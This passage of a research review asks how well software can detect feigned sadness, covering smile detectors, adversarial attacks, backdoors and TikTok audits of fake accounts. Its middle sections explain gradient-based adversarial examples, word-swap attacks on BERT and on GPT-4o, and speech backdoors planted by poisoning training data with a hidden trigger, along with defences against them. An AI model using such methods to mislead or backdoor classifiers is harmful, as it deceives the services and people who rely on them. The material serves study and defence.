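An authenticity detector is useful only if it works on people it wasn't trained on. Researchers test this by training and testing on different people or, more strictly, on different datasets with different cameras and lighting. The recent results of this kind are for smiles, and most rely on UvA-NEMO, a collection of 1,240 smile videos (597 spontaneous, 643 posed) from 400 people aged 8 to 76.

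In *Coupling deep and handcrafted features to assess smile genuineness*, Pawlus, Smolka and colleagues (2025) reached 81.8% accuracy in judging whether smiles were genuine, tested on people who were not in the training data. They combined measurements of muscle movements over time with features learned by a neural network. They also retrained an earlier network using its developers' published code. It scored 74.4%, compared with 82.1% in the original paper, and had strongly overfitted, meaning it had learned details of the training videos that did not carry over to new ones. The published accuracies of other systems may well be several points too high too.

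*HadaSmileNet* (Hasan, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) did better, reaching 88.7% accuracy on unseen people in the same collection. Accuracy fell to 83.2% without measurements of how long each phase of the smile lasted. It fell further when the cheeks were left out (81.9%) than when the lips were (87.6%), which fits the idea that people control their mouths better than their cheeks. A 2017 method was more accurate, at 93.9%, but needed someone to mark points on the face by hand.

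Hasan and colleagues then trained their system on UvA-NEMO and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 90%, 95.2% and 99.6%. The scores are high, but the datasets are unusual. The first, from the BBC, has only 20 clips. The second, SPOS, has 66 genuine smiles and 14 posed ones, so a program that always answered "genuine" would score 82.5%. In the third, MMI, the genuine and posed smiles come from recordings with different resolutions and frame rates. Frame rate affects how fast a smile seems to move from one frame to the next, which could accidentally help a system that relies on timing.

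The nearest equivalent for a mixture of emotions is an older system, from 2019, described by Jia and colleagues. It learned from one dataset, DISFA, and scored 72.1% on another, SPOS, which includes all six basic emotions but only seven people. Software seems able to separate posed smiles from spontaneous ones in strangers about four times out of five, or somewhat better, when the camera is good and the posers have little reason to try hard. For sadness, no comparable evidence supports a figure above the 66% from SASE-FE.

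### Voices, words and bodies

A person can fake a sad voice by acting, or a program can alter the recording, as the privacy tool Emotionless does. The EmoFake dataset covers the second case, with speech in which software has changed the apparent emotion but kept the speaker's identity and words. A detector for such recordings detects traces of the conversion. It could flag a sincere person who uses a voice filter for privacy, and it would miss a good actor, whose unaltered voice contains no such traces. A high score on converted speech is therefore not evidence that a system can detect acting.

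Tests on acted speech can mislead because actors usually record scripted lines in a studio, while spontaneous speech comes from calls, interviews or broadcasts. A classifier that separates the two may be relying on differences in microphones and scripts rather than in emotion, just as a smile detector might rely on the frame rates in MMI. A fair test would record the same people in the same room, both when they are sad and when they are pretending to be.

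Written text gives software even less to go on, because the writer has time to choose every word and there are no involuntary facial movements to detect. Earlier work on televised pleas found that liars used fewer words than honest pleaders, and more tentative ones, but a difference between groups of murderers and bereaved parents is a poor guide to whether a single gloomy post is sincere. The usual benchmarks for emotion in text cannot measure feigning. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, hid the emotion words in 33,679 Reddit posts whose writers had named their own feelings, and asked 14 language models to fill them in. The models, including GPT-4o, often chose a different word from the writer's. Much stronger models have appeared since, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can detect feigning, because the benchmark treats whatever the writer claimed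 to feel as the right answer. If somebody falsely wrote "I feel hopeless", a model that answers "hopeless" is marked correct.

The same problem is more serious with feigned depression. A detector trained on the speech or writing of depressed people and well people may separate the two groups accurately, but that accuracy doesn't show whether it can identify healthy people who pretend to be depressed, because the data included none. Testing that requires a third group who are told to feign depression and preferably rewarded for succeeding. Depression also lasts for weeks, so a few seconds of convincing sadness, real or feigned, is weak evidence of whether someone is depressed. And the groups overlap in ordinary life, as they did among the teenagers in Rasht.

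Body signals seem more promising, because few people can control their skin temperature. Jia and colleagues describe a 2012 system that used thermal images of the face to separate posed from spontaneous expressions with 76.7% accuracy. Heart rate is less useful for detecting sadness because it mainly reflects arousal. Sadness and calm are both low-arousal states, so a slow pulse can't confirm that someone is sad. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* points out that posed and spontaneous expressions often mix, and that people can bring on a spontaneous smile by thinking of a past event. Similarly, someone who thinks about a dead pet in order to look sad may become sad, and their body signals would then match their expression.

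Combining channels helps somewhat, at least with smiles. In a 2007 study that Jia and colleagues describe, software that used face, head and shoulder movements together classified 94% of 202 smile videos correctly, more than with any one alone. The gains are often small. Pawlus and colleagues improved from 80.5% to 81.8% by adding learned features to their muscle measurements, which is less than the typical variation between their test groups.

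A mismatch between channels, such as a cheerful voice with a miserable face, is not a reliable sign of feigned sadness. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) explains that the channels may disagree because the person has mixed feelings, expresses them unusually or is reacting to something in the situation. They may also agree when someone is hiding an emotion well. Existing tests score models on choosing the right emotion when the channels conflict, not on detecting concealment, and some models that take in several channels make little use of the video. An earlier system for detecting hidden emotion added EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but most people will not wear electrodes to use a wellbeing app.

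In November 2026, Wang and Zhou still found no dedicated dataset covering face, voice and text that recorded the outward expression, the inner emotion and whether the person was concealing it. They propose to build one, using participants' own reports or the experimental set-up as evidence of what people felt, but have no results yet. They warn against editing a sad face into a neutral one and calling the result concealment, since nobody in the edited clip was hiding anything.

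### How many flags would be right?

Laboratory datasets usually contain many fakes. In SASE-FE, they make up about half. On a real service, the share of sad displays that are feigned (the base rate) is probably much lower, so a detector with the same error rates would be wrong more often when it flags a display as fake.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sad displays, or 5%, are feigned. If the SASE-FE figures for sadness are detection rates, the detector catches 61.3% of the fakes, or about 31, and misses the other 19. It also wrongly flags 28.5% of the 950 genuine displays, or about 271. Of the 302 displays it flags, only about 10% are fake. A flag therefore doubles the chance that a display is fake, from 5% to about 10%, but a flagged person is still about nine times as likely to be sincere as to be faking.

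The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. In general, with base rate b, a detector that catches a share s of the fakes and passes a share g of the genuine displays has a share of correct flags equal to

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − g)).

The table gives the result for several base rates. The second row optimistically assumes that the pain program's 85% accuracy applies equally to real and fake displays of sadness. The third row is for a hypothetical detector that is right 95% of the time on both.

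| Detector | 1% feigned | 5% feigned | 20% feigned | 50% feigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASE-FE sadness figures | 2% | 10% | 35% | 68% |
| 85% on both | 5% | 23% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% on both | 16% | 50% | 83% | 95% |

Software whose flags would be correct 68% of the time on a laboratory dataset would be correct 10% of the time on a service where one sad display in 20 is fake. At that base rate, a detector needs to be 95% accurate on both real and fake displays for half of its flags to be correct.

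A service could flag only the most suspicious displays, which would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. It could also wait for several flags before treating someone as a faker. That works well if the errors are independent, such as those caused by bad lighting on a particular evening, but badly if they come from the person. Someone whose real sadness doesn't look like the sadness in the training data will probably trigger a flag every time.

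## How easily can an emotion detector be fooled or poisoned?

Technical manipulation can make an emotion detector misread the emotion a person displays. The detector might label a cheerful voice "sad", although a listener may notice nothing odd. When it labels a good actor "sad", by contrast, it has read the display correctly. Manipulation is harder than acting because it requires software and access to the input or the training data, but it can do far more damage. In one set of tests, it reduced the accuracy of speech emotion detectors from about 90% to between 1% and 2%. The tests in this area measure only the detector's output, not how its errors affect recommendations.

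### Small changes in the worst direction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To find one, the attacker searches for the small change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and f is the detector. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label. ε is the maximum size of the change, which the attacker keeps small in the hope that people won't notice it.

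The simplest method takes a single step. For each number in the input, the attacker works out whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, then moves it by ε in the harmful direction:

altered input = x + ε × sign(∇L).

Tiny changes add up because an input contains so many numbers. A three-second clip of speech might reach the detector as a spectrogram, a grid of 128 × 261 = 33,408 values showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. A crude detector might multiply each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results, with a shift of 3 in the total being enough to change the label. An attacker who moved every value by 0.01, up or down depending on which pushes the total toward the wrong label, would shift the total by 3.3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02. Real detectors are more complicated, but they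 respond to small changes in roughly this way.

An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate the harmful direction (a white-box attack), while one who sees only the model's outputs has to try many variations (a black-box attack). The formula above pushes the detector away from the right answer but not towards any particular wrong one. An attacker who wants the label "sad" has to reduce the loss for "sad" instead, which is harder. Most of the results below are for attacks that accept any wrong label.

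### Speech and faces

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024), Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras tried seven attacks on detectors for German, Italian and English speech. They trained the same kind of neural network on three collections of actors' recordings, keeping five emotions in each. For faces, *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports attacks on three leading classifiers, using about 3,000 test photos covering seven expressions. It also introduces a classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table shows accuracy before and after the most damaging attack of each type.

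| Detector | Untouched | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speech | 90.9% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Italian speech | 87.2% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| English speech | 91.1% | 1.7% | 20.4% |
| Faces, APViT | 92.0% | 16.5% | 38.6% |
| Faces, POSTER | 92.1% | 33.8% | 69.8% |
| Faces, POSTER++ | 92.2% | 26.1% | 71.1% |
| Faces, diffusion classifier | 89.2% | 72.3% | 82.7% |

Random guessing among five emotions would be right 20% of the time, so most of the attacked speech detectors did much worse than guessing. The speech and face results aren't directly comparable, because the attackers could alter the recordings and the photos in different ways and by different amounts. One of the black-box attacks on faces had only 50 tries per photo, and an attacker with more tries would probably do better.

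Mild random noise reduced the accuracy of the three leading face classifiers by only one to three percentage points, while the white-box attack reduced it by 58 to 76. A service that tests its detector on grainy photos therefore learns little about how it would perform under a deliberate attack.

The speech results have some weaknesses. Facchinetti and colleagues split the recordings at random, so the same actors could appear in both training and testing, which probably inflates the accuracy on unaltered clips. They dropped "angry" from all three collections and "sad" from the Italian one, so the Italian results don't cover sad speech. People who listened to the altered clips could usually tell that something was wrong because the volume dropped noticeably, but an automated service may have no one listening.

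Facchinetti and colleagues altered the spectrogram, which an ordinary user of an app cannot access. An earlier study they review altered the sound wave itself and raised the error rate from 16% to 48%, where guessing would give 50%. So an attacker who can edit the audio file can do serious damage too. An attack that relied on playing the altered sound into a microphone would be harder, since echoes and background noise would change the sound again.

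### Swapping words

Attacks on text usually replace whole words, because a word can't be altered by a tiny amount. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for such a change to go unnoticed: people must still judge the sentiment as before, the meaning must stay the same, and the text must read naturally. Replacing "expensive" with "cheap", for instance, would fail the first condition.

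Attacks that claim to meet these conditions have been very successful in published tests. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports that changing fewer than 10% of the words reduced the average accuracy of several text classifiers, all versions of Google's language model BERT, to below 10%. Reviews were among the easiest texts to attack. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives an example of a film review that a sentiment detector labels negative, then positive after three words are replaced. The "poor" script becomes "short", the acting that wasn't that "bad" becomes not that "tough", and the "pointless" story becomes "superfluous".

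In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-swapping attacks, partly by asking people to judge the replacements. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning of the text, and they argue that the attacks succeed mainly because the altered text is poor.

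This is a good reason to doubt that the changes would go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the detector was right, because a sentence's meaning can change while its sentiment stays the same. The altered film review still calls the film boring, so "positive" is still the wrong label. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that only 16% to 23% of the words replaced in attacks on sentiment detectors carry any sentiment according to a standard word list. Many of the changes that flip the label therefore involve words that should hardly affect the label.

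Larger language models are vulnerable too. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes automated attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks, which were not specifically about sentiment. The altered texts also misled models not used to create them.

Someone who wants software to label a post as sad can just write something sad. Word-swapping is useful to someone who wants the software's label to differ from what people understand, such as a student who wants friends to know that things are bad without alerting the school's monitoring system.

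### Several channels, and the songs themselves

Recent tests give limited support to the idea that a detector combining face, voice and words is harder to fool because an attacker might have to falsify all three. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, attacked a model one channel at a time on two video collections, one labelled for sentiment and the other for humour, and found some channels much easier to attack than others. To a first approximation, a channel's vulnerability is the size of its signal multiplied by how steeply the loss changes with that signal, and an attacker who concentrates on the most vulnerable channels does more harm than one who spreads the same total change evenly. Zhang and colleagues altered the numbers the system extracts from a recording, so a real attacker would still have to produce a recording that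 yields those numbers.

*SoundBreak* (2026) reports attacks on models that process sound, video and text together. Altering only the sound misled the models in up to 96% of attempts. The attacks often failed when transferred to a different model, and the tests were not about emotion. But they show that unaltered video may not prevent false sound from misleading a model.

Some services, such as Deezer, rely on emotional labels attached to songs. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) attacked networks that rate film music on eight scales, including sadness, tenderness and tension, in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*. Ordinary networks gave very inaccurate ratings to some altered excerpts, often far outside the range of the scale. The alterations were 32 to 37 decibels quieter than the music. Earlier research had found alterations about 40 decibels quieter moderately noticeable,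 so a careful listener would probably have heard these.

### A backdoor that answers "angry"

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, so that the model gives a chosen output whenever a hidden trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, June 2026) presents what it calls the first systematic study of such attacks on speech emotion detectors. The trigger was a quiet snippet of computer-generated speech, about a tenth as long as the average clip. The researchers mixed it in near the end of some training clips and relabelled those clips "angry". A model trained on this data should then label any clip with the snippet "angry", even if the speaker is happy. If a phone line passes angry callers to a person, a caller could play the snippet to get through without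 raising their voice.

The researchers tested four speech models on four datasets. The backdoor lowered average accuracy on clean speech only from 86.99% to 84.63%, so a routine accuracy check might miss it. The table shows the results by dataset. The researchers measured attack success after poisoning 60% of the training clips.

| Dataset | Emotions | Loss of accuracy on clean speech | Attack success, as stated | Attack success, recalculated |
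|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD (Arabic) | 3 | 0.05 points | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| CaFE (French) | 7 | 2.83 points | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 6 | 1.98 points | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 10 | 4.60 points | 82.8% | 78.7% |

The last column gives averages recalculated from the results Huang and colleagues list for each of the four models, because the averages they state do not match those results. The recalculated averages are 0.3 to 6 points lower. The general finding still holds, but the attack on the Mandarin dataset worked less than half the time.

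Even these numbers overstate the distortion, because they include clips of people who really were angry. If every emotion were equally common in each dataset, about a sixth of the Mandarin clips and a third of the Arabic clips would have counted as successes without any attack. The trigger would then have added roughly 30 percentage points for Mandarin and 63 for Arabic.

One detailed example is hard to reconcile with an attack that makes the model label everything "angry". The trigger cut a French-trained model's accuracy, averaged across the seven emotions, to about 2%, compared with 81.4% for a clean model. If the model had labelled every triggered clip "angry", it would have been right about all the angry ones, and the average would have been at least about 14%. In this case the trigger seems to have disrupted the model's labelling more than it steered it towards "angry".

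### How much data would an attacker need?

According to the study's abstract, the attack works at "low poisoning ratios", but the strong results came when 40% to 60% of the training clips were poisoned. On the English dataset, the most easily poisoned model passed 80% attack success at a ratio of about 40%, and another did so at about 50%. The small loss of accuracy is an average over all ratios up to 60%, so it includes milder attacks than those that produced the high success rates. When the researchers poisoned every clip, attack success exceeded 90%, but accuracy on clean English speech fell to between 22% and 29%, a drop that would be easy to notice.

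Someone who slips a few files into a public collection would fall far short of these ratios. To make up 60% of a dataset with 10,000 honest clips, an attacker would have to add 15,000 poisoned ones. That is realistic for someone who supplies or manages the data, such as a vendor, a labelling contractor or an employee, or for someone who trains a detector privately and gives it away or sells it. The recipient never sees the training data, and the model would do fairly well on an ordinary test with clean speech.

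Research on other speech systems suggests that a better attack could need less data. Two studies from 2024 use emotional speech as the trigger for attacks on systems other than emotion detectors, though their names make them sound like attacks on emotion detectors.

Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, attacked software that identifies speakers. They relabelled recordings of people speaking with a particular emotion, such as sadness, as the voice of one chosen speaker. Software trained on these recordings often mistook anyone who spoke with that emotion for the chosen speaker. With only 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98.9% of the time. Sad and neutral voices were generally the best triggers on the two larger datasets. Yao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *EmoAttack*, used software to change the emotion in recordings, and targeted systems that recognise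 spoken commands or verify a speaker's identity. With only 50 to 60 poisoned recordings, their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

In *EmoBack*, a feigned emotion can trigger the backdoor, so an attacker with some acting ability needs no equipment. However, the attack makes the system misidentify the speaker, and neither study shows that so little poisoned data could make an emotion detector mislabel sadness.

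### Training against attacks

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. The developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model their correct labels. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to

minimise the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer part adjusts the model to perform as well as possible against the attack. This takes a lot of computation because the developer has to keep attacking the model throughout training. It also doesn't protect against acting, because the model learns to ignore small changes that shouldn't matter, while an actor makes large changes of the kind the detector is supposed to detect.

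The measured gains vary widely. In an earlier speech study that Facchinetti and colleagues review, adversarial training reduced error rates of 57% and 67% under attack by about 10 percentage points. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* reports that, for BERT on film reviews, adversarial training lowered attack success from 83–86% by only five to nine points, so about three quarters or more of the attacks still worked. Hauser and colleagues cut the success of older word-swapping attacks to below 5% by adding similar altered texts to the training data and processing the model's outputs in an extra step. For models that combine several channels, Zhang and colleagues improved robustness by 11% to 22% on three datasets by concentrating training on the most vulnerable channels.

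Adversarial training can make a model worse at its normal work. In tests on film music, it made the networks clearly harder to mislead, but the correlation between their ratings and experts' ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for one network and from 0.70 to 0.66 for another. Hoedt and colleagues also tested a network that first estimates seven qualities people can understand, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then predicts the emotions from them. It was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks and took less computing time. But its correlation was also 0.67, and it depended on musicians' ratings of 5,000 music snippets. The test set had only about 36 excerpts, so small differences between these networks mean little.

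Changing the type of model can help more. The diffusion classifier in the first table tests each possible expression in turn and picks the one whose description best helps it remove added noise from the photo. It kept 72.3% accuracy under the attack that reduced the other models to between 16% and 34%. But it was about three percentage points less accurate on untouched photos and took 8.6 hours to train, compared with 0.8 to 4.6 for the others. It was also slower to run, at 29.5 milliseconds per photo instead of 5 to 15, though still fast enough for live video.

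### Checking the training data

Huang and colleagues tested no defence against their backdoor, but counting the labels should expose it at the poisoning ratios where it worked well. In a dataset with ten equally common emotions, 10% of the clips should be labelled "angry". After an attacker has poisoned 60% of the data, more than 60% of the clips have that label. A count would not catch an attacker who poisons 2% of the clips. To detect that attack, a developer could search for the same snippet of sound in many clips with the same label, although an attacker might respond by varying the snippet.

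Schoof and colleagues tested defences for models with a backdoor, using their speaker-identification systems. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean recordings, cut attack success by up to about 40% and barely affected accuracy at the best settings. Heavier pruning damaged the network's normal performance. Another method, STRIP-ViTA, mixes other speech into each incoming recording and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously constant. It failed in practice because even when the researchers accepted a 25% or 50% rate of one kind of error, the rate of the other kind remained high. Schoof and colleagues suggest that the method suits fixed triggers, such as a tone, better than variable ones, such as an emotional voice. If so, it might work better against Huang and colleagues' snippet, but nobody has reported that test.

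Checking where training data comes from would address the problem earlier. A developer can record who supplied and labelled each clip, and limit how much comes from any one source. If no source may provide more than 5% of the data, an attacker who needs 40% to 60% would have to control at least eight to twelve sources. None of these studies measured how well such limits work or what they cost. The limits would probably exclude some cheap scraped data and leave developers with smaller datasets, and they would not protect a company that buys a finished detector without its training records.

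## How far does a show of sadness change one person's feed?

When a detector mislabels someone's emotion, that person notices only what the service shows them next. The closest evidence on how false signals change this comes from audits of TikTok. Researchers create test accounts, use them to show interest in sad or mental-health videos, and record what the app's main feed, the "For You" page, then offers. Nobody behind these accounts is sad, so the interest is faked.

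The audits measure how much one person's feed changes when that person behaves as though they wanted sad content. The accounts fake only behaviour, such as how long they watch a video, and not a face or a voice. The audits don't show that TikTok infers anyone's emotions. If a feed fills with sad videos after an account lingers on them, the software may have estimated the viewer's mood, or it may have treated sadness as another topic of interest, like cooking.

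### Seven days of feigned interest

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts from US internet addresses during the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, each account made two searches. Half the accounts used phrases expressing distress ("I feel depressed and lonely"), and the other half used phrases asking for help ("depression help"). Each account then watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each.

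After that, the accounts scrolled through 40 videos a day from the feed. They watched each one for about seven seconds, enough time for a language model to judge whether it was about mental health. Engaged accounts then watched the mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Avoidant accounts did the reverse, and passive accounts skipped every video after six to eight seconds. None of them liked videos or followed other accounts. The table shows the average share of videos about mental health.

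| Behaviour | After distress searches | After help searches |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Passive | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Avoidant | 12.6% | 10.9% |

The engaged accounts differed from the passive ones only in how long they watched, and their share was 25 to 29 percentage points higher, a large effect for a signal that requires only watching time. This difference excludes any effect of the mental-health searches that every account began with. Without accounts that never searched, nobody can tell how much of the passive accounts' 16–20% came from the searches and how much TikTok would have shown them anyway.

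The labels are also rough. The model that assigned them, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to include doubtful cases. In a check on 100 videos, it found every mental-health video that a human annotator had marked, but 37% of the videos it flagged were about something else. These figures are consistent with 12 correct flags and 7 wrong ones, in which case the model would wrongly flag about 8% of unrelated videos. At that rate, the true share of mental-health videos would be about 40% for engaged accounts and 3% to 5% for avoidant accounts.

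Jamie and colleagues argue that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, because mental-health videos never disappeared from the avoidant accounts' feeds. The effect may be real, but this experiment can't establish it. From the second day onwards, those accounts received only about 8% to 12% sensitive content, and labelling errors alone could account for most of that. The averages in the table also include the 14 search results, which make up nearly 5% of each account's videos.

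The type of search affected the mix of videos more than their number. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful ones. The labels for harm are weaker still, with an F1 score of 65%. The appendix gives two figures for the share of harmful videos that engaged accounts received, 22.5% with the search results included and 42.4% without them. The 14 videos from the search results are far too few to explain the gap.

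### Earlier tests with sad accounts

The best-known figure, 93%, is much higher and much older. It comes from a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than a hundred automated accounts, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. Reporters programmed one account, kentucky_96, to be interested in sadness and depression. According to Marketing Magazine's *How TikTok's algorithm works*, the 15th video the account saw was a sad one about losing people, which it watched twice. TikTok showed it another sad video, about a breakup, 23 videos later. After about 80 videos, the feed turned to love and dating, but the account swiped past most of those videos and lingered on ones about depression and anxiety. 9to5Mac reports that after 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos the account received were about sadness or depression.

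That 93% shows how far a feed could go in 2021 for one account that pursued sadness single-mindedly. The account had no matched account for comparison, and the figure is weak evidence of how far a typical feed goes now. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce several published audits, found that the overall findings had changed significantly, and warned that such results are valid only for a short time. Its researchers had to rewrite their code during the study because the app kept changing.

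Amnesty International (2023) and two technical partners ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were potentially harmful videos on that subject, roughly ten times the volume shown to comparison accounts without that interest. That implies about 5% for the comparison accounts, a lower baseline than for the passive accounts in the 2026 test. When researchers scrolled by hand and rewatched anything about mental health, such videos filled more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

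For Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher manually ran three accounts posing as 13-year-olds in France. Sad videos appeared in each feed within five minutes, before the account had signalled any preference. The researcher watched such videos twice and skipped everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely mental-health videos, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.

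In the second, more controlled part of the test, researchers copied stretches of one account's viewing history onto new automated accounts and let TikTok's software update. They then collected the next 201 recommendations without watching any of them, so that the measurement didn't alter the feed. Sad or depressive videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations when they were 4.9% of the copied history, and 16% when they were 7.6% of it.

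Amnesty International presents this as TikTok more than doubling the share of sad videos. That comparison is a little unfair to TikTok, because the 4.9% is a share of all the videos in the history, including those the account skipped. It therefore greatly understates the preference an account shows by skipping most videos and watching the sad ones twice. The better comparison is with the baseline accounts, which watched only harmless content. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 12 automated accounts, two for each condition, but the share of sad recommendations rose with the share of sad videos in the history.

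Depressive and self-harm videos together peaked at 21.4% in the automated feeds, a lower level than in the manual ones. Some of the original videos were no longer available when the researchers replayed the history, which weakened the signal. A real phone may also send information to TikTok that the automated set-up did not.

### Is it the mood or the subject?

In all of these tests, the accounts chose sad videos about a particular subject, usually mental health. A 2025 experiment tried to separate the effect of the mood from that of the subject. Its designers built a program that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to learn which TikTok videos to like to get more of a chosen kind. The program's likes made no discernible difference when it aimed for sad videos regardless of subject, but when it aimed for sad videos on a particular subject, it received 1.5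 to 2 times as many as a control account, and up to 3 times as many when the subject was mental health.

Each condition had only one run, so a twofold difference could be partly luck, and a modest effect could fail to show up at all. Still, the pattern makes sense. Sad videos about mental health share hashtags, creators, soundtracks and a regular audience, which a recommender can use to link them. A sad video about a dead dog and one about exam results may have none of these in common, so a recommender would have little basis for linking them unless it represents mood directly.

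Other results suggest the same. In the 2026 audit, "I feel depressed and lonely" and "mental health advice" led to nearly the same amount of mental-health content, although only the first expresses a feeling. After kentucky_96 watched several sad videos about heartbreak, TikTok offered the account more videos about relationships, which matched their subject. The account's further choices then led it to videos about depression.

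Audits of ordinary topics can also help check whether TikTok reacts strongly to sadness itself. If it does, feigning an interest in mental health should change a feed more than feigning an interest in food. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested cooking, fitness and sports betting, and Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, tested gaming and food.

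| Feigned interest | How the accounts showed it | Share of feed | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Searching, then longer viewing | 45% | Jamie and colleagues |
| Cooking | Searching, then full viewing | 44.5% | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Sports betting | Searching, then full viewing | 44.5% | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Fitness | Searching, then full viewing | 38% | Kaplan and colleagues |
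| Gaming | Rewatching, liking and following | 67.4% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Food | Rewatching, liking and following | 52.3% | Baumann and colleagues |

The figure for mental health is about the same as those for cooking and betting. The figures for gaming and food may be higher because those accounts sent stronger signals by also liking the videos and following their creators. The comparison is rough because the audits ran at different times and used different numbers of videos, but it gives no reason to think that a show of sadness changes the feed more than a show of interest in other subjects. The relative change can be very large for a rare subject such as betting, which made up only 1.5% of the feed for accounts that skipped everything, compared with 8.5% for cooking.

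So a person who wanted to make their TikTok feed gloomy would probably do better to choose a specific sad subject. TikTok may still label videos by mood. Its 2024 risk assessment, quoted by Amnesty International, describes measures against showing "concentrated content" on sadness, grief, loneliness and similar themes, which would be hard to do without some way to recognise sad videos. But labelling a video is different from estimating how the viewer feels, and the results of these audits could come from a system that makes no such estimate.

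### Bots and real people

TikTok told the Wall Street Journal that bots don't behave like real users. The objection has some merit, because a real person gets bored, likes a friend's holiday video and falls asleep with the app open. Kaplan and colleagues say they don't expect real users to see the same degree of personalisation, and Amnesty International makes a similar concession about its manual tests.

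The objection is weaker for feigned sadness. Someone pretending to be miserable on the app will linger on every sad video and skip the rest, much as the bots did. How long they would keep it up is unknown. On the accounts that Baumann and colleagues ran, matching videos clearly increased after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, so the person would not need to be very patient. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (Analysis & Numbers, 2025), a Danish study of data from 219 mostly young people, found that the heaviest tenth of TikTok users watched an average of 895 videos a day.

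The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos from the unscripted viewing histories that nearly 900 Americans donated. One of them was a woman who could not get rid of videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). About 9% of her videos concerned mental health, far below 45% or 93%, although she had been actively interested in the subject for two years.

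For each mental-health video that a person watched or skipped, the Post's reporters compared how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were also about mental health. They calculated that it took 2.2 skips on average to cancel the effect of watching one mental-health video to the end, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics. This is the best evidence that mental health is unusually hard to remove from a feed, but it conflicts somewhat with the results from the test accounts, where mental health looked like any other subject.

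Unlike a controlled test, the Post's method can't isolate the effect of a single video. Someone who finishes a video about depression may be in the mood to finish the next one too, so the later rise could come from everything they watched in that period. If people's interest in mental health comes in longer spells than their interest in cats, mental health will look stickier even if TikTok treats both subjects the same way. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who collaborated with the Post, suggested that mental health may be sticky because people want it only some of the time. TikTok, which had already rejected evidence from bots, also dismissed this analysis of real people's viewing, saying it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

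Other donated data are harder to compare. The Danish study classed about 2% of the videos in its donors' TikTok feeds as potentially harmful, but that category covered explicitly violent or discriminatory material, not sadness, and the donors were volunteers. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* describes an analysis by Griffiths and colleagues of more than a million videos from users' records. People with eating disorders received disproportionately many videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, even allowing for what they had explicitly liked. Such records show what real users received, but not what the same person's feed would have looked like without a given signal. Researchers still need test accounts to make that comparison, which is necessary for measuring distortion.

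A username can also send a false signal. According to *Exploring How Youth Use TikTok for Mental Health Information in British Columbia*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created teenage accounts, some with "lose weight" in their usernames. In the first half hour, those accounts were three times as likely as the standard ones to be shown harmful content about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, and 12 times as likely to be shown such content about self-harm and suicide alone. If that result still holds, a few typed words can change a feed before the user has watched much.

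### How a false mood builds up and fades

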